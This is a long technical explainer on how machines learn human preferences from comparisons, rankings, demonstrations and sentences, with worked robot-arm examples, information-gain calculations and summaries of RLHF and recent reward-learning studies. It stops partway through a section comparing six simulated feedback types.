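# Learning what users want from rankings, demonstrations and dialogue

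## Three ways to tell a machine what you want

Preference elicitation is any procedure for finding out what a person wants so that a system can act on it. In machine learning, the person's answers replace an objective that nobody has managed to write as a program. Researchers collect these answers in three main forms: choices between options, demonstrations of the wanted behaviour, and ordinary sentences.

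Suppose a robot arm must fetch a spoon from the far side of a stove without passing over a hot pan. Its owner could watch two videos, one where the arm reaches straight across the pan and returns in 4 seconds, and one where it goes around the pan and takes 6. If she picks the detour, she has given a comparison. With a third video, of a very wide detour that takes 9 seconds, she could give a ranking: short detour, then wide detour, then straight path. She could also guide the arm around the pan by hand, which would give the system a demonstration from which it would have to infer what she wanted.

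She could also talk to the robot. She says that she wants the spoon and that the arm must keep clear of the pan because the pan is hot. The robot asks whether the arm may cross the pan once the pan has cooled, and she agrees. This dialogue contains a constraint (a condition that behaviour must never violate), the reason for it and an exception. Her choices and her demonstration don't show whether the arm may cross a cold pan, because no video included one and the pan was hot when she guided the arm.

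### From feedback to a reward function

A machine needs all of this in a form it can optimise, usually a reward function, which is a rule that scores behaviour by how much the person wants it. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to behave in ways that score highly. Writing the rule by hand is hard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The rule would have to work from the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation often produces behaviour that scores well without being what the person wants. For example, a robot arm rewarded only for fetching a spoon quickly would move straight over the pan.

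So researchers leave parts of the rule unspecified and use the feedback to fill them in. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık's 2022 Stanford doctoral thesis, mostly uses a simple rule, a weighted sum of measurable features of the movement. In the spoon example, the arm could lose 1 point for every second it takes and w points for every second it spends above the pan. The straight path takes 4 seconds, 1.5 of them above the pan, so it scores −4 − 1.5w. The short detour scores −6 whatever w is. The system has to learn w, which measures how much the owner minds the arm passing over the pan.

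A comparison bears on w through the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers path B to path A:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(A) − R(B)))

R is the reward of the whole path. When the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as B's reward increases relative to the alternative's. Suppose the system starts with three candidate values of w and treats them as equally likely. The owner then picks the detour.

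| w | Reward of straight path | Reward of short detour | Probability that she picks the detour | Probability of this w after she has picked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −6 | 12% | 6.5% |
| 2 | −7 | −6 | 73% | 39.9% |
| 4 | −10 | −6 | 98% | 53.6% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, which here means dividing each probability in the fourth column by the column's total. One click nearly rules out an owner who doesn't care about the pan, but does little to distinguish an owner who minds somewhat from one who minds a lot.

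The model never treats an answer as certain, which allows for misclicks. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that any given answer is random, since people make some errors even when one option is far better. They liken rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Adding 100 points to every path changes no predictions, because only the gap matters. In larger systems a neural network replaces the weighted sum, and training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

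For a ranking, researchers use an extension called the Plackett–Luce model, which treats the ranking as a series of choices, first the best of three and then the best of the remaining two. Noise aside, the owner's choice of the short detour implies only that w is above 1.33. Her ranking also puts the 9-second detour ahead of the straight path, which raises that lower bound to 3.33.

No value of w can express "never", though, because a weighted sum trades off every term against the others. At w = 4 the straight path scores −10, so the arm will cross the hot pan whenever the quickest way round takes more than 10 seconds. If the owner wants a hard constraint, somebody has to add it as a separate rule.

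Demonstrations need inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour sensible. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well. The owner guided the arm round the pan although a shorter path was open to her, so values of w near zero explain her path badly. For both comparisons and demonstrations, Bıyık assumes that the probability of a choice grows exponentially with its reward. The person chooses between two paths in a comparison, and among all the paths the arm could have taken in a demonstration. A "rationality coefficient" sets how closely her choices follow her reward function, with zero meaning that she chooses at random.

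A machine needs a translator before it can use sentences, and a language model is one candidate. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) collected remarks from people with paralysis about an assistive robot and had a language model turn them into decision trees. For example, a remark about feeling unsafe when the robot comes close can become a default distance of "medium", plus a rule that raises it to "high" when the robot approaches the user's side. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes systems in which the language model writes the reward function as Python code.

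The alternative is a trained encoder, a network that places sentences and movements in one shared space so that the system can match a phrase to the change in movement it describes. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) mentions one such system, which learns from phrases like "move farther from the stove". The paper also gives the standard objection that sentences are rich but vague. For example, "keep clear of the pan" doesn't specify whether 5 centimetres from the handle is far enough, but a user could show this by choosing between two videos.

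Some methods combine comparisons with descriptions in people's own words. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), annotators can name a quality in their own words and then pick which of two movements does better on it. A single reward model learns to score movements on whatever quality is described in text.

### Why language models learned from comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge samples of a system's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and reinforcement learning trains the system against that model. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, gave the method its modern form. They wanted to train systems on tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour without being able to perform it, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Contractors compared pairs of clips, each 1 to 2 seconds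 long, and took 3 to 5 seconds per answer. Each experiment needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time, and people judged less than 1% of the systems' behaviour. The team asked for comparisons rather than scores because people found comparisons easier in some domains and the answers were just as useful.

OpenAI later applied the method to a language model that follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, hired 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time, learned to imitate such demonstrations on about 13,000 prompts. Contractors also ranked the model's outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Reinforcement learning against that reward model produced InstructGPT. Evaluators preferred a version with 1.3 billion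 parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, which largely explains why the method became popular.

They also preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a model trained on the demonstrations alone. This isn't a fair comparison of rankings with demonstrations, because InstructGPT learned from both and so had feedback on far more prompts.

The case against demonstrations rests more on argument. Kaufmann and colleagues argue that many reward functions can explain the same demonstration, that someone has to be capable of giving a good one, and that the learner struggles to outdo the teacher. People also often demonstrate something other than what they would want from a machine. Bıyık cites a driving study by Basu and colleagues suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. He adds that robot arms with many joints are hard to steer, so a clumsy path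 may reflect the difficulty of the controls rather than what the person wants.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) formalizes the complaint about ambiguity by proving that comparisons narrow down the reward function strictly further than demonstrations do. A demonstration only ranks the shown path above other paths from the same starting point, whereas a person can compare any two paths. But the proof concerns the full set of comparisons, which is more than anyone will answer, and it doesn't measure how much a single answer reveals. Bıyık worries that a single comparison reveals less than a demonstration, because a demonstration shows an action at every moment, while a comparison shows only which path the person liked better.

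Comparisons are still common in robotics, but people no longer make all of them. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) lists some reward models that learn from human choices and others that learn from the choices of a vision-language model, a network that handles both images and text.

### Information, minutes and effort

Arguments about which feedback is best tend to mix up three quantities. Information per answer is how far one answer narrows down the reward function. Information per minute also depends on how long the answer takes. Effort per answer is how demanding the answer is for the person, mainly in cognitive load, the share of working memory that a task occupies.

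The gap between the first two can be large. A choice between two options yields at most one bit, the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. At 3 to 5 seconds per answer, the contractors of Christiano and colleagues could supply at most 12 to 20 bits a minute, ties aside. Shankar and colleagues asked ten adults with paralysis to compare robot configurations on video, and the participants averaged 41 comparisons in 30 minutes, or about 1.4 a minute. The ceiling per answer is the same and the ceiling per minute differs roughly tenfold. (The procedure called for up to 153 comparisons, because it asked about every pair. Shankar and colleagues argue that active querying, which chooses each question by how much its answer should teach, would still ask too much of these users, but their study did not include it.)

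The number of answers can also understate how much work a person does. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) allows equal numbers of ratings and comparisons, but the comparisons would require a person to assess twice as many movements. A longer task does not necessarily feel harder. Participants in the paralysis study spent 4 minutes 10 seconds on a questionnaire and 6 minutes 16 seconds on free remarks, yet on average they rated the remarks as less demanding mentally and physically.

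Response time is the easiest measure of effort to collect, but also the crudest. People may answer slowly because the question is hard or just because the video is long, and they may answer quickly because they have stopped caring.

The usual instrument is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that NASA developed for people who operate machines. After a task, people rate it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. In the version that *The Impacts of Human-Cobot Collaboration on Perceived Cognitive Load and Usability* (2023) describes, each scale runs from 0 to 100, and people then rank the six by how much each affected their overall feeling, which sets the weights in the total. Other studies skip the ranking and report the "raw" TLX. *Comparative Analysis of Programming by Demonstration Methods* (2024) did so and also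 shortened the scales to 0–10, so comparing scores across studies is unwise.

A total can also hide which kind of effort changed. In *DexDirect* (2026), people demonstrated tasks by moving a robot's arm by hand. Mental demand was 1.77, compared with 3.19 for the less taxing of two remote-control systems, but people had to do the physical work of moving the arm. *Comparative Analysis of Programming by Demonstration Methods* found hand guidance more burdensome than using a virtual marker, which didn't require people to move a robot. The claim that demonstrations are tiring is therefore hardly testable unless the device is specified.

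All these ratings record how a task felt. To measure load more directly, experimenters add a second task, such as watching for a signal and responding to it. If the main task fills working memory, the responses should be late or wrong. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026) reports both measures for 16 people who steered a robot arm by joystick or with the help of their gaze. The mean raw TLX score was 32.5 for the joystick and 18.3 for gaze, but accuracy and response time on the monitoring task were practically identical. Monitoring slowed the arm work less, on average, under gaze control, so people may have used their spare capacity to keep the arm moving. An experimenter who looked only at the second task would have concluded that the two interfaces took the same effort.

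## The information argument for language, with a worked example

The case for language usually starts from the fact that a comparison gives at most one bit of information. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, argue that this limit makes robots ask people too many questions, and that a remark like "the robot should move faster" is much more informative. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, make the same case for training language models and place text between a one-bit label and a full demonstration.

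The limit comes from the number of possible answers, and we can calculate it the same way for other kinds of feedback. An answer with M possible values carries at most log2(M) bits, and it reaches that limit only if all M values are equally likely.

| Answer | Most it can carry | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 1 bit | one of two videos |
| Ranking of N options | log2(N!) | 2.6 bits for three videos, 6.9 for five |
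| Demonstration of T steps with A possible actions at each | T·log2(A) | 40 bits for 20 moves in four directions |
| Sentence of n words from a vocabulary of V | n·log2(V) | about 100 bits for ten words from a vocabulary of 1,000 |

The last figure is too high, because most strings of ten words are nonsense. But a choice from even a small set of sensible sentences can convey well over one bit, and a speaker can always add another clause to convey more.

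### Capacity and information gain

These figures are capacities, the most that an answer could carry about anything at all. A system learning someone's preferences benefits only from the part that bears on those preferences. Information gain measures that part:

information gain = H(answer) − H(answer | w)

Here w stands for the unknown preferences and H for entropy, the average of log2(1/p) over the possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each. The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is to the system. The second measures how unpredictable it would be to someone who knew w, which is the noise in the person's answers. Bıyık's course lecture *Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates this with a fair coin and an informant who lies 5% of the time about how it landed. The informant's report provides 1 − 0.286 = 0.714 bits of information.

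The same quantity equals H(w) − H(w | answer), the uncertainty about the preferences before the answer minus the expected uncertainty after it. So an answer cannot remove more uncertainty about the preferences than the system had before receiving it.

The spoon example had three equally likely values of w, which is 1.58 bits of uncertainty, so even a demonstration with a capacity of 40 bits could teach the robot at most 1.58 bits. The owner's choice between the straight path and the short detour has an expected gain of 0.964 − 0.499 = 0.465 bits, less than half of the one bit that a comparison can carry.

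### Six preferences

Suppose a kitchen robot has to learn whether its owner wants it to keep clear of hot pans, move slowly, announce itself, put things down on her left, work while she eats, and tidy up afterwards. These six yes-or-no preferences are independent, and both answers to each are equally likely. There are 2⁶ = 64 possible profiles, so the robot starts with 6 bits of uncertainty.

If the owner never makes mistakes, the robot can show her two videos that differ in one respect and learn 1 bit from her choice. Six such comparisons identify her profile. No scheme of errorless comparisons needs fewer on average, since each answer provides at most 1 bit.

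The robot needs many more comparisons if she makes mistakes. If 90% of her choices are correct, each gives 0.531 bits, and 6 / 0.531 gives a minimum of about 12 comparisons. At 75%, each gives 0.189 bits, and the minimum rises to about 32. A real procedure would need more. For example, the robot could ask about each preference three times and go with the majority. That takes 18 comparisons, and at 90% reliability there is still a 16% chance that the robot gets at least one of the six preferences wrong.

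Now suppose she says "keep away from the hot pan, and don't rush". This settles two of the six preferences, so the robot gains 2 bits if it understands her. If it misreads each preference 20% of the time, without knowing when, it gains only 0.56 bits, about as much as from one comparison that is 90% reliable.

The result changes again when we account for the time each kind of feedback takes. The table below uses assumed times, not measured ones. To give a comparison, a person watches two clips and takes 1 second to choose. To give a sentence, they watch one clip and speak for 15 seconds.

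| Feedback | Bits per minute, 2-second clips | Bits per minute, 20-second clips |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison, 90% reliable | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| Comparison, 75% reliable | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Sentence about two preferences, understood | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| Sentence about two preferences, each misread 20% of the time | 2.0 | 1.0 |

With short clips, a reliable comparison is almost as fast as a sentence the robot understands and three times as fast as one it often misreads. With long clips, even the often-misread sentence is faster than the comparison, because the owner has one less video to watch. So the argument for language is strongest when each option takes a long time to view, as it does with a physical robot.

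These rates apply only at the start. If the owner repeats a remark about the pan that the robot has already understood, the robot learns nothing new. If she never thinks to say where things should go, the robot stays uncertain about that until it asks.

### Any feedback as a noisy choice

The reliabilities in this example are made up. To calculate what an answer is worth, a system needs a model of how preferences produce answers, and ideally one that covers clicks, movements and sentences alike. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose treating all feedback as a choice from a set of options, which the person makes with some noise:

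P(c* | r, C) = exp(β · E[r(ψ(c*))]) / Σ exp(β · E[r(ψ(c))]), with the sum over every option c in C

C is the set of options, c* is the one the person chose, and β is the rationality coefficient. The function ψ, which Jeon and colleagues call the grounding, translates each option into robot movements. The formula includes ψ because the reward function r scores only movements, and an option may be a sentence. If an option fits several movements, E averages their rewards.

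| Feedback | Options | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | the two movements shown | the movement itself |
| Demonstration | every movement the person could have shown | the movement itself |
| Sentence | every instruction the person could have given | all movements that fit the instruction, equally likely |
| Switching the robot off | switch it off, or leave it alone | the robot stops where it is, or carries on as planned |

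For two videos and β = 1, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. The spoon example illustrates how it applies to sentences. Suppose the arm can take the straight path, the 6-second detour or the 9-second detour, and the owner can choose from three sentences. "Keep clear of the pan" fits both detours, "be quick" fits the straight path, and "any way you like" fits all three.

| w | Probability that she says "keep clear of the pan" | Probability of this w after she has said it | Probability of this w after she has picked the detour |
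|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 26% | 27.6% | 39.9% |
| 4 | 66% | 69.6% | 53.6% |

The sentence "keep clear of the pan" removes 0.56 bits of uncertainty, and the click removes 0.32. But the expected gain over everything she might say is 0.43 bits, slightly less than the 0.465 from the comparison. A choice among three sentences could convey up to 1.58 bits, but their meanings overlap and she chooses among them noisily. A larger set of sentences, such as "keep clear even if it takes twice as long", could teach the robot more if it knows which movements each one fits.

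The set C is also a weak point. In a comparison the two options are known, but with a demonstration or a sentence the system has to guess which options the person considered. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a worse reward function. The set also affects what a sentence means. For example, a robot that stands still obeys "do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so.

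A system can use the formula to compare the expected gain from different kinds of feedback and ask for the best one. Jeon and colleagues tried this with demonstrations and comparisons in simulated 25-by-25 mazes, where the reward depended on three unknown weights. They allowed ten queries for each of 50 hidden reward functions and averaged the results. Demonstrations narrowed down the weights fastest at first but soon levelled off, while comparisons were slower but ended up more precise. This is expected given the limit on information gain, since a demonstration's large capacity matters less once there is little left to learn. The answers were simulated and free of errors, and the team did not account for the person's time, although they note that the formula could include it.

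### Why constraints favour language

Jeon and colleagues give an example in which a person compares two paths for a robot, one across a rug and one around it. Her choice of the path around the rug shows that she minds the robot crossing it, but because both paths reach the goal, it doesn't show how much she wants the robot to get there.

This problem is especially severe for constraints, because a comparison can reveal one only if an option violates it. Suppose that one pair of videos in 20 shows an arm passing over a hot pan. After 20 random pairs, there is a 36% chance that the owner has never seen it happen. Active querying could construct the right pair, but only if the system already treats the hot pan as something she might care about. With a physical robot, somebody would also have to let the arm break the rule to film it.

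Comparisons can't establish "never" either, because even a preference for a very long detour only raises the lower bound on w. The instruction "Never pass over a hot pan" states the constraint directly and applies to stoves and paths that no video has shown.

Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, calculate how much this could save. Their system searches a list of H candidate constraints for the K that the user has. It picks a candidate, produces outputs that satisfy it, and keeps the candidate only if the user's feedback never contradicts it. If the system uses feedback only to detect contradictions, it has no guide to which candidate to try next, and the number it tests grows roughly in proportion to H. If it can also extract the name of a violated constraint ("I wanted something from the 90s"), the number grows roughly with K/p, where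 p is the chance that informative feedback yields the name of a missing constraint. With 10,000 candidates, three real constraints and p = 0.5, K/p is 6 and H is 10,000, leaving out logarithms and constants in the number of tests.

The constants are large, though. For three constraints and 60 candidates, the number of tests that guarantees success is higher with names than without, even if the system never misses a name, so the advantage is provable only for longer lists.

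The experiments are more encouraging. Li and colleagues used a version of Mastermind, a game in which the player has to find hidden colours. Their version had three positions and 3 to 20 colours, which gave 9 to 60 candidate constraints.

| Candidate constraints | Tests without names | Success without names | Tests with names | Success with names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.1 | 100% | 3.9 | 100% |
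| 30 | 29.4 | 98% | 6.8 | 100% |
| 60 | 50.8 | 74% | 18.1 | 99% |

Names cut the number of tests by more than half throughout. But the number still rose more than fourfold as the list grew, and K/p doesn't depend on H if p stays the same. One likely reason for the rise is that the system goes back to guessing whenever it has no named constraint left to try. Each test could also take up to 15 rounds of feedback. A program supplied the feedback here, but few people would be willing to give that much.

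### What theory can guarantee

Constraints are one case of the more general question of how much faster a system can learn from sentences than from scores. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, study a learner that never sees its reward. It acts, receives a sentence, and rules out the hypotheses that don't fit it. Each hypothesis is a text that fully describes the task, such as a description of a user's taste in films.

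Xu and colleagues measure difficulty by the transfer eluder dimension. This is the length of the longest list of actions in which each action's reward is still uncertain after feedback on all the earlier ones, meaning that two surviving hypotheses disagree substantially about it. When the dimension is small, feedback on a few actions settles the reward of all the others.

Their main example is a puzzle whose solution has L steps, with S options for each step. The figures in the last column are for L = 5 and S = 10, again without constants.

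| Feedback on an attempt | Dimension grows with | For L = 5, S = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is correct | S^L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S·L | 50 |
| What that step should have been | L | 5 |
| The whole correct solution | a constant | 1 |

This is the basis for the claim that language can be exponentially faster than reward, but the baseline is very weak. A first guess has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right, so the reply is almost certain to be "wrong" and its information gain is about 0.0002 bits. If someone could answer evenly balanced yes-or-no questions about the solution, 17 answers would be enough to identify it. The result therefore shows that explanations are more informative than a verdict that is nearly always the same, but it doesn't show that they beat well-chosen comparisons by a similar margin.

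Xu and colleagues also prove that, by this measure, learning from language is no harder than learning from reward as long as the feedback distinguishes any two hypotheses at least as well as their rewards do. Saying "Nice try" after every attempt would fail that condition because the feedback would be the same under every hypothesis.

The HELiX algorithm keeps every hypothesis that fits the feedback so far. If one action is best under all of them, it takes that action. Otherwise, it acts on the most optimistic hypothesis. Its regret, the total reward lost compared with always acting optimally, grows with the number of rounds T at most as T^(3/4), leaving out other factors. The bound on average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes 16 times as many rounds.

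The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- The true hypothesis is among the candidates, and the learner can work out from any hypothesis how good each action would be.
- The learner has a "verifier" that can check how well a hypothesis fits a sentence.
- On average, no wrong hypothesis fits the feedback better than the true one.

The third assumption allows for noise but not for systematic misunderstanding. If an owner says "faster" whenever the robot hesitates, and the robot always takes this to mean a higher top speed, more feedback will make it more confident in the wrong hypothesis.

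In their experiments, Xu and colleagues used a language model in place of all these parts. HELiX collected more reward in Battleship and Minesweeper than the same model reasoning through one hypothesis at a time. They say it remains uncertain how well current models can come up with plausible hypotheses from past feedback.

### What the listener already knows

All of this assumes that the listener understands the sentence. A robot that understood "keep away from the hot pan, and don't rush" would gain 2 bits from it, but a robot that knew no English would gain 0. A click requires much less prior knowledge, because the designer has already fixed what each button means.

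Knowing about people in general helps the robot whether it receives a sentence or a comparison. Suppose it knows that 90% of owners who worry about hot pans also want it to tidy up, and that 90% of those who don't worry would rather it didn't. It then starts with 5.47 bits of uncertainty instead of 6. The robot still gains 2 bits from the sentence and 1 bit from an errorless comparison, so it ends up closer to the full profile with either kind of feedback. This knowledge is therefore not an argument for language, which specifically requires knowing what words mean for the task at hand.

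Hirota and colleagues acknowledge that learning a reward function from remarks is "doomed" without information about how the remarks relate to the task. So before any user says anything, they train their encoders on pairs of movements labelled with how the two differ. The person who later gives a remark doesn't have to supply those labels, but somebody does, and a full account of the effort needed to learn from language would include that work.

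Bıyık reports that the encoders were 84.9% accurate in one simulated environment and 82.9% in another. If that accuracy carried over to a remark about one evenly balanced preference, the remark would provide 0.39 or 0.34 bits, less than a comparison at 90% reliability. This conversion is rough because the accuracy figures come from a test of the encoders, not a conversation with a user, but it suggests that language's theoretical advantage can disappear at ordinary error rates.

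Li and colleagues come closer to a direct test. In a film recommendation task with simulated users, they gave three prompting methods the same feedback in three forms: the raw text, a yes-or-no signal for whether the feedback contradicted what the system was trying, and the name of the violated requirement. The methods included Reflexion, in which the model writes notes on its failures, and Self-Refine, in which it revises its own answers. All three used Qwen3-4B, a small language model.

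| Method | Raw text | Yes or no | Named requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 17% | 27% | 40% |
| Reflexion | 26% | 35% | 42% |
| Self-Refine | 21% | 26% | 32% |

The raw text contained the most information but led to the fewest successes. Each figure comes from 100 runs, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance, and a stronger model would probably read the text better. The pattern also did not hold in a game of twenty questions, where Self-Refine succeeded 73% of the time with raw text and 19% with yes-or-no feedback. All three methods reached 100% in that game when given the requirement by name, which suggests that the difficulty lay in interpreting the feedback.

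A system can also protect itself against misreadings. The theorem of Li and colleagues assumes that the system never extracts a false constraint. To test what happens when it does, they replaced a share of the extracted requirements in the film task with wrong ones of the same type, such as the wrong decade. One system tested each requirement before adopting it, and the other adopted it at once.

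| Share of requirements replaced | Success, testing first | Success, adopting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 23% |
| 20% | 74% | 16% |
| 50% | 60% | 8% |

The figure of 0.56 bits in the kitchen example applies to a listener that knows how often it misreads and discounts what it hears accordingly. A listener that takes every reading as fact can end up worse off than if it had heard nothing, because it rules out options the user would have liked.

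However, this caution depends on reliably detecting when feedback contradicts a guess. The system could still do this correctly in these tests. But when Li and colleagues used a language model to do it, in the version of the system that doesn't use names, the share of runs that produced an acceptable recommendation at any point fell from 57% to 21%.

Testing also requires more answers from the user. With one test per guess, the system with names succeeded 65% of the time, after an average of 4.4 rounds of feedback. With up to five tests per guess, it succeeded 73% of the time when limited to 20 recommendations and 86% when limited to 60.

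## What demonstrations, comparisons and rankings each contribute

A robot can also get around the one-bit limit without language. It can start from a demonstration, so that it needs fewer comparisons afterwards. It can also choose each comparison based on what it expects to learn from the answer, or ask the person to rank several options at once.

### Starting from a demonstration

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, 2019) combines demonstrations with comparisons because demonstrations may be clumsy and learning from comparisons is slow. Its method, DemPref, uses demonstrations to form a rough prior, an initial estimate of how likely each reward function is, so the comparisons have fewer reward functions to tell apart. DemPref also uses the demonstrations to improve the questions it generates. In numerical experiments, it was significantly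 more efficient than a standard method that actively chose its comparisons.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), by Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, uses demonstrations first, then comparisons to narrow down what the person wants.

The spoon example illustrates how a demonstration sets the prior. It uses the same three paths and three equally likely values of w, the penalty for passing over the pan. The first column of results below gives the robot's belief if the owner guides the arm along the 6-second detour.

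Now suppose she finds the arm hard to steer and it slips straight across the pan. What the robot learns from this depends on the rationality coefficient β, which is lower if the robot expects her to be clumsy.

| w | After a good demonstration, β = 1 | After the slip, β = 1 | After the slip, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 76.0% | 46.2% |
| 2 | 40.1% | 22.5% | 32.6% |
| 4 | 53.2% | 1.5% | 21.2% |

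With β = 1, the robot treats the slip as strong evidence that she doesn't care about the pan. If she then picks the short detour over the straight path in a comparison, the robot still assigns w = 0 a probability of 34%. With β = 0.2, the same choice lowers that probability to 11%. Comparisons can therefore correct for a bad demonstration, but they do so much faster if the robot's model already allowed for clumsiness.

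The good demonstration taught this robot about as much as a single click did, but only because the example has just three paths. A real arm could move in a vast number of ways, and a demonstration is evidence against all the ones the person didn't choose.

### Choosing the next comparison

After the demonstration, the robot has to decide what to ask. In active querying, it repeats the same loop for every question:

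1. Draw a sample of reward functions that fit the feedback so far.
2. For each candidate question, predict the answer under each sampled reward function.
3. Ask the question with the highest expected information gain.
4. Update the belief with the answer, using Bayes' rule.

The table covers four questions the robot could ask after the good demonstration and splits the unpredictability of each answer into noise and information gain.

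| Question | Unpredictability, bits | Part due to noise, bits | Information gain, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path or short detour? | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Straight path or wide detour? | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Short detour or wide detour? | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Two detours that she likes equally | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The robot should ask about the straight path and the wide detour, because a person with w = 2 would probably take the straight path and a person with w = 4 would probably take the detour. Without the demonstration, the comparison with the short detour would have been more informative, at 0.47 bits against 0.39. But that comparison mainly tests for w = 0, which the demonstration has already made unlikely.

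The last row shows why information gain subtracts the noise. If a robot asked the question with the least predictable answer, it would ask the owner to choose between the two detours she likes equally. She would have no basis for choosing, so the robot would learn nothing from her answer, and information gain gives the question a value of zero. Bıyık and colleagues can therefore claim that their questions are both user-friendly and theoretically optimal, because their approach accounts for the person's ability to answer.

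However, the formula treats a question as hard only when the two rewards are close. It doesn't account for long videos or hard-to-see differences between two movements, unless somebody builds these into the model of the person's answers or adds a penalty for each question.

The loop also takes a lot of computation when there are many candidate questions. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask people about groups of words from a list of 5,000, which contains about 26 trillion groups of four. Their program builds each group one word at a time, always adding the word that most increases the estimated information gain. This takes about 20,000 evaluations per question, but it may miss the best group. They give "table" as an example of a word that the noise term makes the program less likely to choose, because people's answers about whether it has a positive connotation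 would be mostly noise.

### Asking for more than one bit

Each answer to a comparison between two options gives a robot at most one bit of information, however well the robot chooses the comparison. Bıyık's thesis therefore also develops questions with more possible answers, such as those where people choose the best of many options, rank them, or rate on a scale how much better one is than another.

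Martín-Urcelay and colleagues measure how much such questions can save. Their system learns to classify words as positive or negative, using an existing embedding that represents each word as a list of 300 numbers. In the simplest version, a person labels one word at a time. In exemplar selection, the person sees several words, picks the most positive or the most negative one, and labels it. In ranking, the person orders all the words by how positive they are and marks where the negative ones begin. With four words, exemplar selection has 8 possible answers and ranking has 120.

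Simulated users gave the answers that trained the system. For each word, they drew a score from a distribution that matched the spread of real people's ratings. The response times came from a separate study of people recruited online. The last column below is the product of the two columns before it.

| Question | Most it can carry | Seconds per answer | Answers needed for 75% accuracy | Total time |
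|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 bit | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Select and label one of four words | 3 bits | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark the boundary | 6.9 bits | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking reduces the number of answers needed by 85% but the time by only 42%, and exemplar selection is slightly faster overall. In a second test, on whether landscape photographs are attractive, ranking needed 84% fewer answers than labelling to reach 63% accuracy. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues did not fit response times for photographs, so the time saved in that test is unknown.

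They then chose questions by information gain per second, not per answer. The best list for exemplar selection had three words, while for ranking, longer lists were better up to ten words, the most they considered. They report that this approach cut the time needed to learn word sentiment by more than 57% compared with actively chosen labels.

That figure is uncertain because the timing study used lists of two to eight words, so the time for ranking ten, about 44 seconds, is an extrapolation. People may also make more mistakes when ranking than the simulation allowed for. Of the 101 participants, 83 passed all the attention checks in the selection task but only 63 did in the ranking task, although the checks used obvious pairs such as "happy" and "sad". The interface may have caused some of those failures, because people also had to position a bar between the positive and negative words.

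The baseline was a label for a single word, not a choice between two options. Both carry at most one bit, so the result addresses the complaint about one-bit feedback without using language. But it doesn't measure how much time rankings would save over the pairwise comparisons robots usually ask for, where a person may need 20 seconds to watch each option.

### Six kinds of feedback in simulation

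Each study so far has looked at two or three kinds of question. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compares six kinds of feedback on the same tasks. It uses ten simulated environments: six in which a body such as a humanoid or a four-legged "ant" learns to move, one with a robot arm, and three with driving. Each has a true reward function, which the program simulating the user had access to but the learner did not.

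They first trained expert systems on the true reward and saved copies at different stages of training. These copies produced short clips of behaviour, up to 50 steps long and ranging from poor to good. The simulated user then gave feedback on the clips.

| Feedback | How the program produced it | What the reward model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Turned the clip's true reward into a score from 1 to 10 | Predict the score |
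| Comparison | Chose the clip with the higher true reward and left out near-ties | Score the chosen clip above the other |
| Demonstration | Let an expert act from a saved starting point | Score the expert's clip above random behaviour |
| Correction | Let an expert act from where the clip started and kept the result if it was better | Score the expert's clip above the original |
| Description | Grouped similar moments and gave each group its average reward | Predict the average |
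| Descriptive comparison | Chose the better of two such groups | Score the chosen group above the other |

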